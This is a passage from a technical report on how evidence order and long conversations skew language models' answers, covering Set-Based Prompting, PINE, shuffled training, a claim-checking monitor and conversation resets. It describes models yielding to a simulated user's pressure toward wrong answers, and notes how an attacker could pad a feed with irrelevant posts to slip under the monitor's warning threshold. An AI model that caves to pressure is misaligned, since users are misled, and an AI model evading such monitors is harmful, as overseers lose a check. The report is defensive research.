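Suppose a prompt has an introduction in positions 1 to 10, then a five-token report of a forced door and a seven-token report of empty camera footage. Normally the door report occupies positions 11 to 15 and the footage report 16 to 22. Set-Based Prompting starts both reports at position 11, so they occupy 11 to 15 and 11 to 17, and the question begins at 18. It also stops each report from drawing on the other, while the question can draw on both. Swapping the reports then changes neither their positions nor the text each can draw on, so the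 model computes the same probabilities for its answer.

This guarantee covers only the items that the user marks as a set. Numbering the items or asking about "the first document" would bring the order back. If the model picks its tokens with some randomness, its answer can still vary between runs. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answer is right.

Set-Based Prompting needs no retraining and slightly reduces computation. But it needs separate code for each model family, and customers who can use a commercial model only through its public interface usually can't make such changes. Its effect on accuracy depends on the model. On MMLU, Llama 2 models did about as well with it as with a typical order, or better, while Llama 3 did about as badly as with its worst order.

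One likely reason for the loss is that the models had never seen this format in training. In *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025), fine-tuning on set-formatted prompts significantly improved accuracy. Another possible reason is that the models can't interpret one item in light of another until they reach the text after the items.

PINE, a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, lets the items draw on each other. It also needs no retraining:

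1. Each document can draw on every other document, while the words within it keep their normal order.
2. The model calculates how relevant the documents are to each other without using their positions.
3. As the model processes each document, it treats that document as the last one and places the most relevant others nearest to it.

The model repeats this in every layer. Since the relevance scores don't depend on the original order, neither does the result.

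Wang and colleagues tested nine models as judges of paired answers. The table shows the accuracy of five of them on reasoning problems, with the average across the two fixed orders added for comparison.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
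| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The researchers measured PINE's improvement against the shuffled results, which gives a gain of 8.1 points for Llama 3 8B. A random mixture of the two orders should score close to their average, but for several models the shuffled score is lower than the score for either order alone. Against that average, PINE's gain for Llama 3 8B almost disappears, and Qwen1.5 72B scores about 7 points lower with PINE. Three of the five models still gain between 3.5 and 6.5 points.

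A design much like Set-Based Prompting, which keeps the two answers from drawing on each other, scored only 56.5% with Llama 3 8B. This suggests that isolating items hurts performance when the task is to compare them. PINE, however, took about twice as long as normal processing for judging pairs and eight times as long for questions with 20 documents, although the researchers had not optimised their code. On the document questions, it was 1.2 points more accurate than normal processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20.

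Egressy and Stühmer combined set processing with fine-tuning. Their version of Gemma 2B scored 65.0% on ARC-Challenge in every order. A conventional version with the same training averaged 56.3% and got only 26.9% of the questions right in every order. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, a single run of the set-based model beat a vote over many orders.

Getting identical results in practice required running the models with 32-bit numbers, because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests used only multiple-choice questions, which are easier to treat as a set than long documents that refer to one another.

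### Training for consistency

Training can reduce order effects without slowing the finished model, but it isn't guaranteed to remove them. In *Order Doesn’t Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on logic problems. For each of about 1,000 problems in a dataset, they added a copy with the premises shuffled. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.7% on problems in their original order, and from 61.8% to 69.0% on shuffled ones. A comparison after equal numbers of training steps suggests that the extra data alone didn't cause the gain.

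The model became better at logic, but the gap between the two test sets widened from 1.1 to 1.7 points. For Llama 2 13B, the gap narrowed from 2.0 to 0.5 points. Shuffled training clearly raised accuracy, but these averages don't show whether individual answers became more stable.

The same team also reordered the steps of written proofs. Each step must stay after every step it uses. Suppose a proof has five steps, where step 3 uses step 2, step 4 uses step 3, and step 5 uses steps 1 and 4. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 must stay in that order, but step 1 can go anywhere before step 5, so only 4 of the 120 possible orders are valid. Training on valid reorderings raised the models' average accuracy by a further 1.4 to 4.6 points over training on the proofs in one order.

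More shuffling wasn't always better. Shuffling both premises and steps did worse than shuffling steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons. In another test, accuracy on problems in their original order was 77.3% with one shuffled copy per problem, 83.5% with three, and 77.7% with five.

Random shuffles can miss the orders that cause the most errors. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that uses a second network to search for them. That network proposes orders of worked examples that increase the model's errors. As the model learns to handle these orders, the second network learns to find harder ones. The developer discards the second network after training, so running the model takes no extra computation.

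On four tasks that Llama 3 8B had not trained on, with four examples in the prompt, PEARL raised the model's score in the worst order from 30.6 to 39.6 and its average from 59.7 to 63.1. The scores measure how closely its answers matched reference answers on a 100-point scale. Training on randomly shuffled examples raised the worst score only to 31.8. PEARL's improvement is real, but the worst order still scored 23.5 points below the average, so the model's answers were far from independent of order.

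Training a model to state accurate probabilities also discourages order effects somewhat. Under a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability that the evidence supports. If it states different probabilities for two orders of exchangeable evidence, at least one must be wrong, and the rule penalises that error. But the penalty can be tiny, so an accurate model can keep a position bias, as the most accurate version of Ibis0 did in the biology tests.

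Training can also penalise inconsistency. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers from separate runs removed much of the early drift. The researchers then fine-tuned models with a loss that penalises such drift, and they report more coherent probabilities without lower accuracy.

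This method makes a model more consistent as it reads its own answers, but not necessarily across evidence orders. A model could hold steady at 80% after reading documents in one order and at 60% after reading them in another. To target order effects, the loss would have to compare the model's probabilities for the same documents in different orders.

### When the order carries information

A method that ignores order can discard useful information. He and colleagues tested this by shuffling proof steps without regard to which steps depended on others. Accuracy was lower than with valid reorderings in 15 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 7.6 points, on a dataset where half the proofs allowed fewer than a tenth of the possible orders.

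Set processing has the same weakness. If a hospital's casualty report and its later correction carry no times, their order is the only clue to which is newer, and marking them as a set removes it. Writing the times into the reports first solves this, because set processing ignores the order of the items but keeps their text.

Ideally a model would distinguish for itself between tasks where order matters and tasks where it doesn't. The fine-tuned models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* did so on two tasks, although their training included no penalty for order effects. Across 50 shuffles of the earlier trials, their probabilities barely changed on the odd-one-out task, where the trials were independent. Their probabilities did change when they chose between money now and money later, a task where the trials depended on one another.

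This answers the objection that a model must be sensitive to order either everywhere or nowhere. But the study used only one experiment of each kind, and a model that ignored the earlier trials would also pass the odd-one-out test. A stronger test would use independent trials that matter a great deal to the prediction, so the model would have to use them all and still give the same answer in any order.

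Order independence also doesn't correct for missing evidence. If someone hides the empty camera footage in the warehouse case, a model that votes over every order of the remaining documents, or processes them as a set, will still overestimate the chance of a burglar.

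## What detects misleading arrangements and gradual drift?

A model that gives the same answer whatever the order of its evidence can still accept a claim that the evidence doesn't establish. To catch this, Hu and colleagues built the Grounded Monitor, a prototype that checks a feed of posts against a claim before a model judges it. Long conversations need other checks, because the misleading material can include the model's own earlier replies.

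### How the Grounded Monitor works

1. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post's relation to the claim. A post "grounds" the claim if it would prove the claim by itself, assuming the post is accurate. An "abductive" post makes the claim plausible but leaves a gap. The other two labels are "undermines" and "irrelevant".
2. The monitor calculates the feed's salience, which is how strongly the posts promote the claim.
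3. It sets the abductive posts aside as assumptions and checks whether any grounding post remains.
4. It warns the model if salience is high and no single post establishes the claim.

For a feed of n posts, of which g ground the claim, a are abductive and u undermine it:

salience = (g + a − u) / (n / 2, rounded up), limited to between 0 and 1

warn if salience ≥ 0.5 and g = 0

Suppose the claim is that a burglar broke into the warehouse, and the feed has seven posts.

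| Post | Label |
|---|---|
| The alarm sounded at 2 a.m. | Abductive |
| The guard found a forced door. | Abductive |
| A van drove off at about that time. | Abductive |
| Two laptops are missing. | Abductive |
| The gate camera shows nobody. | Undermines |
| The warehouse opened in 2019. | Irrelevant |
| The site employs 40 people. | Irrelevant |

Salience is (0 + 4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75 and no post grounds the claim, so the monitor warns. If the last post instead reported that police had caught a burglar inside, salience would rise to 1 but the monitor would not warn.

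The formula counts posts but doesn't weight them by strength. If each abductive post were independent and as strong as the forced door (+6 dB), the feed would raise a 50% belief in a burglary to over 99%. The monitor would still warn, because it tests for proof instead of probability. An attacker could also avoid the warning by adding six irrelevant posts, which would lower salience to 3/7 (0.43), though the padding might make the feed less persuasive.

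The monitor can flag a feed that pushes an unproven claim. But shuffling the posts leaves the counts unchanged, so the monitor can't detect whether the order of the posts affected the model's answer.

### What the alarm detects

Hu and colleagues compared 158 attack feeds with 158 control feeds, which contained randomly chosen posts about the same events, in chronological order. The alarm went off for 91.1% of the attack feeds and 4.4% of the controls. Half of these feeds were attacks, so a larger share of the alarms were real than would be in ordinary use. If only 1% of feeds were attacks, about one alarm in six would be real at the same rates.

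The controls were also easy to tell from the attacks, since nobody had chosen their posts to promote the claim. Average salience was 0.09 for the controls and 0.90 for the attacks. For a harder test, the researchers used the attack procedure to build 80 feeds that promoted true claims. These feeds had an average salience of 0.89, so salience was useless for telling true claims from rumours.

The remaining check is the search for a grounding post. The monitor found one in 38.8% of the feeds for true claims and 6.3% of the attack feeds. It found no direct support for the other 61.2% of true claims. If those feeds reached the salience threshold as often as the attack feeds did, about 60% of the true claims would trigger a warning.

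Some claims can be established only by combining several posts. Two altitude readings, for example, can together show that a plane descended rapidly. The monitor labels such posts abductive, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge as a gap. But this gap explains little of the 61.2%, because 72 of the 80 true claims stated a single fact, such as a death toll, and the monitor found direct support for only 40.3% of those 72.

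The way the researchers built the feeds may explain more. They designed the feeds to suggest a claim without stating it, whereas ordinary reporting of a true event usually states it. The false alarm rate on normal news could therefore be much lower, but the researchers didn't measure it.

A deployed monitor would also have to identify which claim to check. It could check every conclusion the model reaches, but this would require one classifier call per post for each conclusion.

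### Did the warning improve judgment?

Four small open models judged the rumours and the true claims with and without the monitor. Hu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. With the monitor, accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original feeds and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on new feeds with invented names.

However, only the models with the monitor could answer "uncertain", and the warning included an instruction to choose it over "true" if the posts only suggested the claim. The gains therefore combine the effects of the warning and the extra option. To separate them, researchers would need to test each alone as well as both together.

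The scoring also rewards caution. Rumours made up 158 of the 238 claims, so a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 66.4%. With the monitor, the models scored 68.3 to 76.8% on the feeds with invented names, at best about ten points above that baseline, and each scored lower on the original feeds. The monitor reduced unsupported acceptance, but these results are weak evidence that it helps models distinguish true claims from false ones.

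### Restating the task and starting again

In conversations, the simplest remedy is to repeat the information. Laban and Hayashi tried this on four of their split tasks. In one version, the user restated everything in a final message. In another, every message repeated all the earlier pieces. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Format | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
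| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message, then a full recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Each message repeats the earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. It contained the same information as the single message in the second row, yet scores were 14 to 18 points lower, presumably because the earlier conversation was still in the context. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to help more than adding a recap. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then take the summary to a new conversation. The user should check the summary first, since it could contain the model's earlier misunderstanding.

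Recaps can work better when a model searches for documents. Handa and Azad found that recaps could fully restore performance with search systems that first extract names or keywords from the question, but only partly restore it with other systems.

Software can also restart a conversation automatically. *ERGO* (2025) describes a system that measures the uncertainty in a model's next-token probabilities. When uncertainty rises sharply, the system restates the user's messages in a fresh context. The paper reports a 56.6% gain in performance and a 36.3% drop in unreliability. However, a model that has become confident in a wrong answer might not trigger a reset. Each reset also discards the model's replies, which may contain work the user still needs.

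The benefit can be small. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested exploring an idea in a separate branch of a programming conversation. Across 30 scenarios, response quality rose by only 2.5%, although the context was 58.1% shorter.

### Asking again without the pressure

A fresh context can also reveal whether a user's pressure is still affecting the model. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested seven open models on 500 questions from each of two datasets. A simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer and then stopped. Shnaidman measured the remaining effect as

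remaining bias = P(wrong answer after the repair) − P(wrong answer in a clean context)

For Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, the wrong answer had a probability of 9% in a clean context and 92% under pressure. The probability was still 75% after the user told the model to ignore the earlier pressure.

The table shows how many of the 14 combinations of model and dataset returned to roughly their clean-context behaviour after each repair.

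| Repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System instruction to disregard the pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Deletion of all the pressure | 14 |

Deletion succeeds almost by definition, since it recreates the clean context. It is more useful to know that the summaries and reconstructions usually worked, while the verbal repairs usually failed. The standard was strict, so some of the failures were small. In five badly affected combinations, deleting only the strongest message lowered the average bias from 46 to 41 points, and the bias reached zero only when all the pressure was removed.

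Adding trusted evidence without deleting anything also raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%. But Shnaidman built that evidence from the benchmark's reference answers, so 92.9% is an upper limit on what a real search could achieve.

The conversations included both the model's own wrong answers and the user's pressure, so the experiment can't show which caused the lasting bias. Either could explain why brief corrections wore off in Luthra's tests with delusional users.

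### Comparing the current answer with the first

A developer could look for drift by comparing a model's current answer with its first, but this gives the wrong result when new facts should change the answer. In the snowball problem, a model that still answered "three hours" after the user mentioned melting would show no drift even though its answer was wrong.

A better check is to also ask the question in a fresh context that contains all the evidence so far but none of the pressure or earlier replies. Suppose the first answer was A.

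| Current answer | Fresh answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | No sign of drift |
| B | B | The evidence justified the change |
| B | A | The conversation changed the answer without good reason |
| A | B | The model failed to update |

Each check requires one extra call, or several if the developer repeats it to allow for random variation. The hard part is deciding what counts as evidence, because a user who writes "my doctor disagrees" is both applying pressure and offering testimony. The fresh answer can also be wrong, particularly if whatever caused an error in the first answer affects it too.

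### Reviewing the whole conversation

A reviewer can examine the full exchange instead of only the last message. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a reviewer that works in three steps:

1. It reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants.
2. It compares the assistant's work with that specification.
3. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the specification and a summary of the work it judged correct.

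The review raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7% on 107 database tasks split across several messages. Simply deleting the assistant's replies raised it to 69.2%. On 100 coding tasks, the review raised accuracy from 83.0% to 92.0%.

The reviewer should write the specification without seeing the assistant's replies. On a small set of hard maths problems, accuracy was 60% without a review, 80% when the replies were hidden from the reviewer at this step, and 40% when they were visible. Telling the reviewer to ignore the replies didn't solve the problem. The drop was similar on coding tasks, though each figure comes from a single run.

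Requiring a model to summarise the database conversations faithfully didn't help either. Accuracy was 47.7 to 53.3%, slightly below the score with no intervention, and none of the 340 summaries identified an error by the assistant. Shnaidman's neutral summaries probably worked better because they removed the user's arguments for the wrong answer, whereas a faithful summary preserves mistakes.

The reviewer is almost useless as an alarm because it flagged a problem in 94 to 99% of the turns it examined on the split tasks. In a separate test, it removed 97.6% of the false statements the researchers had planted, but it also discarded nearly everything else the assistant had written, including all the helpful passages. The improvement therefore comes from rebuilding the task from the user's messages rather than from finding the errors.

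Deleting the assistant's replies is a problem when they contain essential information. On customer-service tasks that required software tools, it lowered the success rate to 0% for all three models in the main comparison, because it also removed the results of earlier tool calls. The most cautious version of the review scored 7 to 12 points below the untouched conversation, although those differences could be due to chance.

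The full review takes about two extra model calls per turn. On the database tasks, a version that skipped the early turns and limited the number of resets used 41% as many calls and still raised accuracy by 17.8 points.

Monitors for harmful conduct need access to the assistant's actions as well as the user's messages. They also need to flag the conduct in time, which the monitors in Pramod and colleagues' split-task tests often failed to do.

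### Why several models reading one feed aren't independent

Suppose five models read the guard's report of a forced door, and each concludes that a burglary is four times as likely as not. Five independent reports of that strength would give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But the models all read the same report, so the odds remain 4 to 1. Treating their conclusions as separate evidence would overstate the evidence for a burglary by 24 dB.

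Using models from different developers may remove errors specific to one of them, but not errors that come from the feed. An independent check needs different evidence, such as results from a search that starts with the question instead of the posts, though even then two articles may rely on the same witness.

The problem grows when models pass summaries to one another. Hu and colleagues point out that agreement between reports can become easier to see than the source they share. They suggest recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections a model added.

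### Recording sources and inferred links

In the Charlie Hebdo example, such a record might look like this:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Merabet was outside near the start of the attack | Reported in an early post |
| Merabet died | Reported in a later post |
| Merabet was the first victim | Inferred from the two posts; no source for the order of deaths |

A later reader could see from the record that the conclusion depends on an unsupported link. If five reports contained that link, the reader could also see that they repeat one inference without confirming it.

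He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind in *Grounded Continuation*. A language model interprets each message, and ordinary software records what each claim depends on and whether the claim still stands. A new statement passes only if every claim it depends on still stands. If the guard withdraws the report of a forced door, the software can flag every conclusion that depended on it.

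The tests used streams of facts in which later entries replaced 35 to 40% of the earlier ones. Across five models, accuracy on simple questions rose from 46–95% to 94–98%. The system needed 97 to 174 tokens per question, compared with up to 114,500 for the full text. These accuracy figures rely on the benchmark supplying updates in structured form. The system still beat ordinary document search when GPT-4o had to extract the updates from raw text, which is closer to real use but requires a model to interpret every message.

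The check tests whether the recorded support still stands, but not whether it justifies the conclusion. If the interpreting model recorded the two posts about Merabet as sufficient support for "first victim", the claim would pass. Inferred links need to be labeled as such in the record, and something other than this check has to judge them.

### A minimum test for a deployed system

Each defence can perform well on the problem it targets while making another worse, so a developer should test the complete system, including its search tools, memory and monitors, with the defences on and off.

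| Test | What to do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled orders | Put the same exchangeable evidence in six random orders, with the instructions fixed | Changes in the answer and the stated probability |
| Same-ordering control | Run one order six times at the same settings | Changes due to chance |
| Long conversations | Continue for 25 turns with pressure, with facts arriving in pieces, and with neutral chat | Difference from a fresh answer after 5, 10 and 25 turns |
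| Selected true evidence | Compare a feed chosen to promote a false claim with random posts from the same material, and shuffle both | Acceptance due to selection and to order |
| Justified changes | Add corrections, dated updates and strong new evidence | Share of answers that change when they should |

The neutral conversations show how much an answer changes without pressure. The selected-evidence test also needs true claims presented in the same style, to measure how often a monitor warns against a correct claim. For the same reason, "uncertain" should be an available answer both with and without the monitor, and developers should count it separately from "false".

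Cases where a system should change its answer matter as much as the attacks. A system that always answered "uncertain" would never change its answer or accept a false claim, but it would fail every case that requires a change.

With 100 questions, the shuffled orders and their control take 1,200 runs, and the three kinds of conversation, at 25 turns each, take another 7,500 replies. Most companies can afford this, but it can still miss rare failures. A system that passes all 100 cases of one kind could have a true failure rate of about 3%.
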